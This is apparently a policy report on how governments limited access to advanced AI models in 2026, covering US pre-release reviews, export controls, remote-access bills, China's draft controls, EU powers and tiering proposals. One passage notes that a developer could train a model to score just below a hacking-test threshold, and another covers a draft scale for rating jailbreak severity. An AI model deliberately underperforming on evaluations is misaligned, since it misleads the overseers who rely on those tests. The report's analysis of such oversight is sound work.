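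An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Their reason, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, was that a longer review would slow product releases. The order does not explain the choice of 30 days.

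Section 3 ends with a statement that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Two clauses in Section 5 weaken this assurance for developers. One preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used ten days later. The other states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

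### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

The government began staging releases before it had a framework. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this, in a notice quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. OpenAI also objected to such limits as a long-term default.

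On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The public got the models the next day, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The partners therefore had access 13 days before the public.

Accounts differ on how far officials controlled the list of partners. CNBC reported in July that officials were deciding who got access, which the White House disputed. OpenAI's notice said that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI told officials whom it had chosen or that it asked them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as organisations vetted by the government. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) says officials had to approve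 the partners one by one.

The best evidence is a list the government produced in October, in response to a lawsuit, of 28 records it had sent to AI companies, nearly all of them emails. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records identify partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch. Some may concern Mythos 5, which Anthropic was reopening to selected organisations that same week. Whichever model they concern, officials who send a company the names of cleared partners are doing more than noting the company's choices.

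Thirteen days is close to what some in the industry had asked for, and much shorter than the two months between Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5. To judge whether 13 days was enough, outsiders would need to know what the testers found and what software makers fixed before 9 July. There seem to be no public figures on either.

The order also called for a new clearinghouse to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate the fixes. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, five days after GPT-5.6 reached the public, though it said GOLD EAGLE had already begun taking reports. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), GOLD EAGLE relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about threats. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended it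 for only months at a time.

Outsiders may also learn less about the tests than before. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order.

### The secret framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official didn't say what the framework contained, and told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through the text with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

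Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the government's 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

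Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Test results are more useful if the tested model is the one that people will get. But if testers find a serious problem that late, the developer has at most a few weeks to fix it before the planned launch. Testing an earlier version would leave more time, but the results might no longer apply after further training.

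The government still hadn't published the framework's text by early November. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government handed over 132 pages that month, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides also reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

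Its letter of 30 October withheld everything it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Among other grounds, the letter cites the exemption for national security, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. Officials may have classified the text afterwards, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

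Some of this can reasonably be kept secret, because a developer that knew the hacking test in detail could train a model to score just below the threshold. The order classifies that test but not the framework, whose rules on deadlines, confidentiality and choosing partners would not help a company cheat on the test.

### Is this a licence?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system in practice, though no single step created one. First the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI, knowing what had happened to its rival, accepted a limited launch and then waited for approval to go further. Conner argues that the export controls made every later government request an implicit threat.

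On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of OpenAI's limited launch that the order had in practice created an involuntary pre-approval system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls it "soft compliance" because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

The order makes the framework voluntary, and Section 3 rules out reading it as a licence. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that the administration couldn't have required a permit without a statute to support it, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

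That argument works against a formal permit. It helps less when a company agrees to an official request, because a judge then has no order to cancel. The satellite companies that withheld images of Iran in 2026 were in a similar position.

| | Formal licence | The order's text | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | Yes | No | OpenAI agreed to a request |
| What happens if it releases without approval? | Penalties set by law | Nothing under the order | Unknown, but Commerce had just used export controls |
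| How long can the government take? | Often set by law | Up to 30 days before partners get access | 13 days with partners |
| Can the developer appeal? | Usually | The order creates no right to | No known procedure |

For the leading closed developers, Conner's description seems more accurate than the government's. These developers are unlikely to treat the review as optional after Kessler warned in July about the "tools" that the export control bureau can use on companies that don't take part. But the system leaves out open models, and probably many companies with less advanced models. The evidence for Conner's description also comes largely from two companies in one month. A developer that declined the review and released its model anyway would provide a better test, but no such case has come to light.

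A government could stage releases without licensing them if developers could refuse without penalty. It could offer expert testing that companies can't do themselves, or help with warning the makers of vulnerable software, and let developers decide whether that was worth a month's delay. For the offer to be credible, the Commerce Department would have to promise publicly not to impose export controls on a company merely for declining, though it could still act on specific evidence of danger. The developer with the most to hide could still opt out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies this as one of the gaps in a voluntary scheme. It also warns that the review may be too short to find the risks.

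An informal system can also be worse for companies than licensing. An applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria, gets a decision and can challenge it, but OpenAI had no such procedure in June.

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. He objects that this administration did so without a statute, public rules or any check from Congress or the courts.

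### Who chooses the partners

Under the order, developers and the government select the trusted partners together. In the October letter, the government said it withheld the 28 records because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director. AI companies therefore appear to send in lists of customers, and officials clear some of the names.

This is quick, and officials don't have to find suitable defenders themselves. But it favours organisations that already buy a lot from the leading AI companies. A volunteer who maintains free software used by thousands of banks may not be a customer of any of them. Protect Democracy makes the same complaint about independent and open-source developers, who seem to have no way to become partners. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get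 access to covered models where appropriate. Few of these are likely to be among an AI company's largest customers, so officials would have to add them deliberately.

Any criteria beyond the two purposes in the order are secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public won't learn how the government reaches its decisions or which companies benefit. A rejected company can't tell whether officials doubted its security, thought it unimportant or never considered it. It would also struggle to find an official to ask. 高 reports that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary lead the work jointly, and that the White House has put no single department or official in charge.

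Early access can be worth money. A security firm that gets a model before its competitors can advertise what it found, and a software company can build a product on the model while others wait. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's advice to clients, treats the undefined criteria as a competitive issue for this reason. The advantage was small with GPT-5.6 because it lasted only 13 days, but it could be much larger if the partner stage lasted months, which the order permits. "Secure innovation" is broad enough to cover ordinary product development. The government could reduce the advantage by letting partners use the model only to find and repair flaws until the public gets access.

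AI companies also compete over the rules. Three of them commented on the draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that others may have to decide whether to take part without having seen the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the text published.

Conner raises a more political concern. He says that before an election, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that officials chose partners for such reasons. But outsiders couldn't tell if they had, and the administration was already in a bitter dispute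 with one of the developers whose releases it was reviewing.

If the government published every partner's name, attackers would learn whose accounts were worth stealing. It could instead publish the criteria, the number of applicants and approvals, and the kinds of organisation it accepted, and release the names once the public had the model. The names of GPT-5.6's partners stopped being useful to attackers in this way on 9 July. The government could also give rejected applicants a reason and a second reviewer. Appeals would have to take days rather than months, because a company that wins one after the public release gains nothing.

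## Can graded access rules be enforced across borders?

When a user in Brazil sends a question to a model in Virginia, text crosses the border while the model's weights stay in Virginia. The US government has limited foreigners' access mainly through export law, so its power over that user depends on whether the provider has exported anything.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that giving customers remote access to computers was not an export. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes three advisory opinions on cloud computing, where customers use someone else's computers over the internet.

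| Year | Situation | BIS's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A customer creates controlled technology on a provider's computers and downloads it | The provider isn't the exporter |
| 2011 | A provider's foreign IT staff can reach controlled data that customers have stored | The provider needs no deemed export licences for them |
| 2014 | Customers use software on a provider's servers without downloading it | Nobody has exported the software |

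The 2014 opinion covers the situation closest to a hosted model, whose users never download the weights. But BIS wrote each opinion about particular facts, long before anyone sold access to a model that generates its own answers. Under the 2009 opinion, a customer who creates controlled technology on rented computers and sends it abroad is responsible for the export. That reasoning is less convincing when the provider's model generated the technology for the customer.

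Mayer Brown reads Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic as treating use through an API as a controlled "release", although the three opinions to the contrary were still on BIS's website at the end of that month. The firm also doubts that a model fits the legal definition of technology, which is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick didn't identify what that other item would be.

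*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds it unclear how much the letter covers. Lutnick defined an export as the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States", which could cover only the model's weights. Anthropic also blocked ordinary use of the model, but a company facing criminal penalties would naturally choose the broader reading.

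Lutnick's second letter suggests that the broader reading was right. It allowed foreign employees of listed organisations to use Mythos 5. Those employees had no copy of the weights, so they wouldn't have needed permission if the order had covered only the weights. No court ruled on the point, so providers have to plan for two conflicting official positions.

US law also bars Americans from knowingly providing services that support military intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries. A provider that learned a customer worked for Chinese military intelligence would have to stop serving it, whether or not a model's answer counts as an export. This rule is hard to enforce because such customers are unlikely to identify themselves.

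### Would the Remote Access Security Act cover models?

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Its supporters mostly had chips in mind. A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in a data centre abroad. Bill Huizenga, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." IAPS cites reports suggesting that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would increase its advanced computing power by about 60%.

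The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, covers far more than chips. It applies to a foreign person's access, over any network connection, to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. According to IAPS, this appears to include online software, and therefore hosted models.

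The bill's definition covers a foreign person who uses an item from a different location, even if both are in the same country. A French engineer in Ohio who used a server in Virginia would count, but an American in Paris wouldn't. Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told the House that the bill was about people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text before the House applied to any foreign person.

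Baumgartner's description fits the Senate's version better. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced that bill, *S. 3519*, in December 2025. IAPS explains that it covers only infrastructure services, in which a customer rents computing power and runs its own software. It doesn't cover finished software or platform services, in which the provider also supplies the tools for building and training software.

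| | June 2026 letter | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which users | All foreigners, and everyone outside the US | All foreigners | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Which items | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the control list |
| Which services | Unclear, though Anthropic blocked all use | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
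| Hosted models | Yes, as Anthropic applied it | Apparently yes | No |

Under the Senate bill, BIS could stop a Chinese company from renting American chips to train a model but not from using Claude. It also couldn't stop the company from training the same model through a managed platform, which IAPS considers a serious gap. IAPS proposes extending the bill to platform services, including any that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model. That wording would cover hosted fine-tuning, and a determined official could argue that sending requests to a model counts as operating it. IAPS leaves Congress to decide whether to cover finished software, but argues that covering it with clear limits could be better than leaving officials to stretch powers that are poorly suited to it.

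The bill was still pending in June 2026. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. S. 3519 went to the Senate Banking Committee on the day it was introduced, and the *Remote Access Security Act* page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists no later action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

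Even if the House bill passed, BIS would have to write rules about which items and users need a licence. The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to tell two congressional committees what risk the rules address, how they address it and what they might cost the economy, but the committees could not veto the rules. The bill also covers negligent access, so a provider could face civil penalties for careless checks, which would give it a reason to turn away foreigners it could lawfully serve.

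### China's line between service and technology

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their catalogue of export controls. The catalogue has one list of technologies nobody may export and a much longer list of restricted ones, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has translated it. The commerce ministry invited comments on the proposal until 15 November (商务部, 2026).

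A ministry spokesman set out the test in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview from the state broadcaster's news service. The question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. For a restricted model, that gives these results:

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Not covered |
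| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other local deployment abroad | Covered |
| A new open-source release | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| A model already published | Not covered |

This rule is much easier to follow than the US order of June, because a developer knows where it has installed a model and doesn't have to check anyone's nationality. But the draft leaves out most of the misuse that worried officials in Washington. A hacker in Europe could send requests to a restricted Chinese model through its API, and the export rules would not apply. The ministry cites the danger of AI-written malicious code as a reason for the controls, but someone who wants such code needs the model's output more than its weights.

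荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), or ranks among the world's ten most capable. By 荣's account, three Chinese models meet the parameter threshold: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt because the draft doesn't restrict public technology. ERNIE 5.0 isn't exempt because its developer, Baidu, keeps it closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It is exempt because DeepSeek published it.

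A rule that requires licences for the ten highest-ranked models adjusts as the field improves, unlike a threshold set at a fixed number of operations. But a developer may not know whether it needs a licence until others have tested its model, and another company's launch could push the model out of the top ten a week later. Officials would also have to decide whose ranking counts.

Other parts of the draft depend on facts that outsiders can hardly check. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that China would ban the export of models trained on its "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights whether it was trained on such data. Under the ministry's interim system, in force since the day of the announcement, exporters judge for themselves whether their technology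 is on the list. If it is, they must register the recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price.

Registration applies to transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put a foreign owner in control. 荣 connects the new controls with Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. A rule about files and servers alone would not have covered this case, because a developer that moves abroad takes its technology along.

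An account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration didn't open a new market for the company.

### Europe's power over its own market

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so the European Commission doesn't have to decide whether anything was exported. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to order providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and to fine providers that don't comply.

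To comply, a provider has to know which users are in the EU, which is easier than knowing their nationality. Italy was an early test of blocking users by location. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others elsewhere in Europe. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

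The block had a real effect, but not for long. It probably held better for companies, which have lawyers and sign contracts, than for individuals. Whether such a block is useful depends largely on the government's aim. If the Commission wants a provider to fix its model, losing European business customers for a month may be enough pressure, even if students in Milan still get through. If the model could help someone make a weapon, a block that ordinary programmers can get round in two days is close to useless.

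The Commission's threat is also weaker against a company with no European business to lose, and weaker still once a model's weights are public. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 denied people and companies based in the EU rights to the versions that could interpret images, but the files still worked there.

### What a provider can find out

Latham & Watkins suggests that cloud companies prepare for the US bill by screening customers, checking their network locations, managing who can log in and keeping records of use. These measures are all worth taking, and each gives a provider different information, but even combined they don't give it everything it needs to comply with a nationality rule.

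| What the provider can check | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Which country the payer banks in | Who uses the account |
| Identity document | The holder's name and a nationality | Whether the holder has another nationality, and who is typing today |
| Company records | Where a business is registered and who owns it | Which employee or customer sent the request |
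| Network address | Where the last machine in the connection is | Where the person is |
| Place of processing | Where the model ran | Anything about the user |

The provider can partly check a network location by timing replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to make the trip both ways, so:

**greatest distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds**

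A machine that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that a machine is far away, since it may be nearby on a bad connection. A machine that replies quickly may also be relaying messages for somebody much further away. Near a border, distance is a poor guide to which country a machine is in. Detroit, for example, is just across a river from the Canadian city of Windsor.

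EU countries have until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens digital identity wallets, which can store a person's nationality and let them share it online without handing over a copy of their passport. A provider could use a wallet to confirm that someone is French. But the US rule for deemed exports depends on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and the provider won't learn from a French wallet that its holder became a Canadian citizen last year.

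No document can prove end use (what the person does with the model's answer), because the use happens later, on a machine the provider can't see. A business customer can promise in a contract to use the model lawfully, which helps the provider in court but doesn't show whether the customer will keep the promise.

Resale makes graded access rules harder to enforce across borders. Chinese companies, for example, reached Claude through resellers. A provider may sell access to a cloud company, which sells it to a software firm, which builds it into a product for a bank with staff in six countries. Each company knows its own customer but may not know anyone further down the chain. The provider can write its rules into the first contract and require each company to pass them on, but it can't easily check whether they all did.

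Good checks by most resellers don't solve the problem, because a buyer needs only one bad one. Suppose each reseller independently turns away 90% of ineligible buyers. Somebody who tries 20 of them gets in with a probability of:

**1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%**

A provider can require resellers to attach a code to each final user. This lets the provider spot a user who goes through several resellers, without needing the user's name. But it relies on resellers to assign the codes honestly, and a dishonest reseller can give one user many codes.

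### Which levers survive the border

The table assumes that a government has full legal power over its own companies. Columns two through five show where the user or the model is.

| Lever | Domestic user | Foreign user of a domestic provider | Foreign host holding the weights | Provider under a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response latency | Works | Works | Works if the host cooperates | Fails |
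| Rate limit | Works for each account | Works for each account, but several accounts are harder to trace to one user | Works if the host cooperates | Fails |
| Safeguard strength | Works, and vetting can relax it | Works as one standard for all; vetting is less reliable | The host can remove the safeguards | Fails |
| Release delay | Works until release | Works unless an early user shares access | Works until the host gets the weights | Fails, and a rival's launch can make a domestic delay pointless |
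| Fine-tuning rights | Work on hosted models | Work on hosted models | The host can retrain the model | Fail |
| Weight access | Works until a release or leak | Works until a release or leak | Stops only further transfers, if the host cooperates | Fails |

An access setting is easy to enforce across borders when it is the same for everyone. If a provider caps every account at 50 requests a minute, its servers treat a request from Lagos exactly like one from Chicago. A rule that gives foreigners a different setting is harder to enforce because the provider has to work out who is foreign. A government that wants enforceable limits on foreign users would often do better to tighten the standard setting for everybody and relax it for those who prove they qualify. The burden of proof then falls on people who want more access, and anyone wrongly refused still has the standard version. However, the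 standard version also becomes worse for citizens.

Enforcing access rules against a foreign host depends on cooperation from the host or its country. An American developer that licenses its model to a German cloud company can require the same caps and safeguards in the contract, and a German court can enforce them. If the host breaks the contract, the developer may have to wait months for a judgment while the model keeps running. If the host stole its copy, there is no contract to enforce, so the developer's government has to ask the host's government for help.

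A government has no direct control over a model whose provider is under a rival state's jurisdiction. Ansari rated most controls inadequate against a state that runs its own models. The government can act only indirectly, by barring the service from its market, forbidding its own agencies to use it, or limiting the chips the provider buys. None of these measures changes what users elsewhere can get.

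The table's last column doesn't show one useful exception. Whoever runs the server controls how the model can be used there, even if someone else developed it. When an American cloud company hosts Kimi K3, the US government can order that company to cap requests or add a safeguard classifier, and the model's Chinese developer can't lift the cap. The order wouldn't bind people who run the model on their own machines, but most businesses would rather rent a large model than buy the hardware for it. So a government can regulate much of the domestic use of a rival country's open model, but almost none of its use abroad.

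This is also why Washington and Beijing each prefer foreigners to use servers run by its own companies. The US Diffusion Rule and the Chinese draft restrict where the weights go but leave ordinary API access alone. A foreign customer on such a server is subject to every available control, including being cut off.

### Countries that depend on someone else's models

The June order was alarming for allied countries because it treated them the same as rivals. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a British hospital, just as it would to serve a Chinese one. It would even have needed one to let Britain's AI Security Institute keep testing the model.

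Participants in RUSI's workshop complained that evaluators depend on private companies. A British evaluator of an American model also depends on the US government, and a good relationship with the company does not protect the evaluator from that government's decisions.

Chinese open-weight models seem to offer a way around access restrictions, and many start-ups and research institutions use them. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that if Beijing cut off access to the models, it would hurt these users more than China's AI industry. She thinks Beijing isn't doing so now but is making clear that it can.

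Depending on an American provider is more dangerous than depending on Chinese open models. If Washington orders the provider to stop, a foreign hospital loses the model that day, whereas if Beijing stops new open releases, the hospital keeps its copy and falls behind over the following months. A country that can tolerate a somewhat weaker model can protect itself against a cutoff by keeping a good open one running, though it then has to add safeguards and check the model for hidden faults. This doesn't help with work that needs the best models, such as finding software flaws before attackers do.

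Allies could also ask for copies of closed American models to be hosted in their own countries. That would protect them from a sudden order to cut off access only if a local company held the weights and had the legal right to keep running them, which would weaken American control. A developer might accept this for one or two close allies, but each additional company holding the weights increases the risk of a leak.

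A less drastic answer is for governments to recognise each other's vetting, as some already do in defence trade. Since September 2024, US rules have let approved organisations in Australia and the United Kingdom receive many controlled military items without a separate licence for each transfer, and the Australian and British governments help approve those organisations. AI rules have so far used cruder criteria. The Diffusion Rule sorted companies by the country of their headquarters, and China's commerce ministry promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for purposes such as training and technology sharing.

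A British authority could check a hospital's security team and issue it a signed digital credential listing the team's members and the work they may do. An American AI provider would verify the signature and put the team in the right access tier. The authority could consult company and police records that the provider can't see, and the team would go through one set of checks instead of one for every provider. The second June letter is a partial precedent, since its list of approved organisations could also have included names put forward by the British or Japanese government.

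Users would tend to apply through whichever country checked least, so the governments would need to agree on a minimum standard and audit each other. They would also need to be able to cancel a stolen credential within minutes. The US government would have to promise allied users some notice before overriding a credential, because otherwise those users would be no safer than they were in June.

Allied governments would still disagree about particular companies. US officials were reportedly worried about a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos. If Seoul had vouched for the company and the US government had objected, Anthropic would have obeyed the US government.

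## How could a statute set and adjust the grades?

In 2026, US officials limited access to AI models mostly through letters, informal requests and a secret framework. A statute could instead publicly set out who gets how much access, who decides, and how a company or user can object. Three states have the closest existing statutes.

### Do the state laws grade access?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an annual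 independent audit from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls a first for any state.

None of the three regulates models by degree of access. The California text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Letting people chat with a model, letting them fine-tune it and publishing its weights therefore all count as deployment and require the same transparency report. The report must describe any general restrictions on use, but the developer doesn't have to impose any.

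The laws can still enforce limits that a company sets for itself. If a company promises in its framework that only vetted defenders will get a model without cybersecurity safeguards, breaking that promise can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York law also allow up to $3 million for each later violation. But a company can't be penalized for breaking a promise about access that it never made, and it can loosen its framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

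Much of the hacking that worried officials in 2026 also seems to fall outside these laws. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a break-in that a criminal directs may not count. A single incident must also threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so 20,000 separate thefts of $50,000 would not qualify even though they total $1 billion.

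New York briefly had something closer to an access rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text and dropped the ban. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

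### The parts of a graded access law

| Part | What legislators must decide | A workable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which models the law covers | Tested ability at named dangerous tasks |
| Levers | Which settings the government may fix | A closed list in the statute |
| Values | Who picks the numbers | The company proposes, and an agency accepts or replaces them |
| Evidence | What supports a setting | Independent tests of the version that users will get |
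| Notice | How soon a change takes effect | 30 days, or one day in an emergency |
| Appeal | Who reviews a decision, and how fast | Someone outside the agency, within ten days |
| Expiry | When a setting lapses | After six months, or 14 days for an emergency change |
| Records | What the company keeps and publishes | All settings, plus totals for applications, refusals and misuse |
| Penalties | What the company pays for | Failing to apply a setting or run a required check |

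Training compute is a poor trigger on its own. Ansari points out that a capability might take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass but only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or samples many answers. Compute is still useful for deciding which developers must run the tests, because they can estimate it before training begins.

The list of levers should include limits on what a model may do with other software, which the literature on this subject often leaves out. All four providers that Ansari examined let customers restrict the tools a model can use. For example, a rule could let a model write an exploit but not run it against a live website.

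Fining a company for every ineligible user would encourage it to block all users, as Anthropic did in June. A company that ran the required checks properly should not pay a fine when someone deceives it.

### Three proposals

Toh and Jain give the most detailed account of how to assign a model to a tier. They rate a system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

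**tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)**

A developer can't move a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. A model can go up a tier until its developer shows that the safeguards work. Toh and Jain would have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, define the tiers.

Taking the maximum will put many systems in the top tier. An agent that works for long periods with authority to act on someone's behalf scores 3 out of 4 for autonomy, which pushes it towards the tier for vetted organisations. Many ordinary coding agents now work this way.

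The proposal also doesn't set values for its levers. Toh and Jain define a maximum breadth of access that falls as capability, autonomy and stakes rise, and grows with demonstrated safety, but a regulator couldn't calculate a rate limit from that definition. The formula doesn't account for the release of equally capable open models, so a restriction could stay in force after it stopped being useful. The proposal doesn't cover notice, appeals, expiry or penalties.

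A law also needs a trigger for tightening access after release. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
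- how easily attackers can find it

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the fault soon, but they can't lower it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools scores CJS-0, whatever its other features. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The bypass behind the June order might also have scored CJS-0, since weaker models could match its results in Anthropic's tests. The draft doesn't specify who scores jailbreaks or settles disputes, attaches no consequences to the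 levels, and covers only hacking.

The scale's fourth criterion, ease of discovery, would create another difficulty in law. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0 on it, while a public one gets the maximum score. This makes sense as a measure of urgency, but if a CJS-3 rating triggered legal limits, someone could raise a jailbreak to that rating by posting it online. A statute could use the first three criteria to decide whether to act and the fourth to decide how fast.

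Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could act without a new statute by listing models with certain technical features under 0Y521, a holding category for items that have no permanent place on the export control list. The Defense and State Departments have to agree to an entry, which lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to another category. In January 2020 BIS used the category for a narrow type of software that automates the analysis of geospatial images, and required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada.

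This would improve on the June letters, because every developer could read the same description and the control would have an end date. But BIS would still have to write that description, which means turning "good at hacking" into something a developer can test. An entry also determines only whether an export needs a licence. It can't limit an American's use, and it would cover foreigners' use of an API only if remote use counts as an export, which Mayer Brown doubts.

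### Who should set the numbers?

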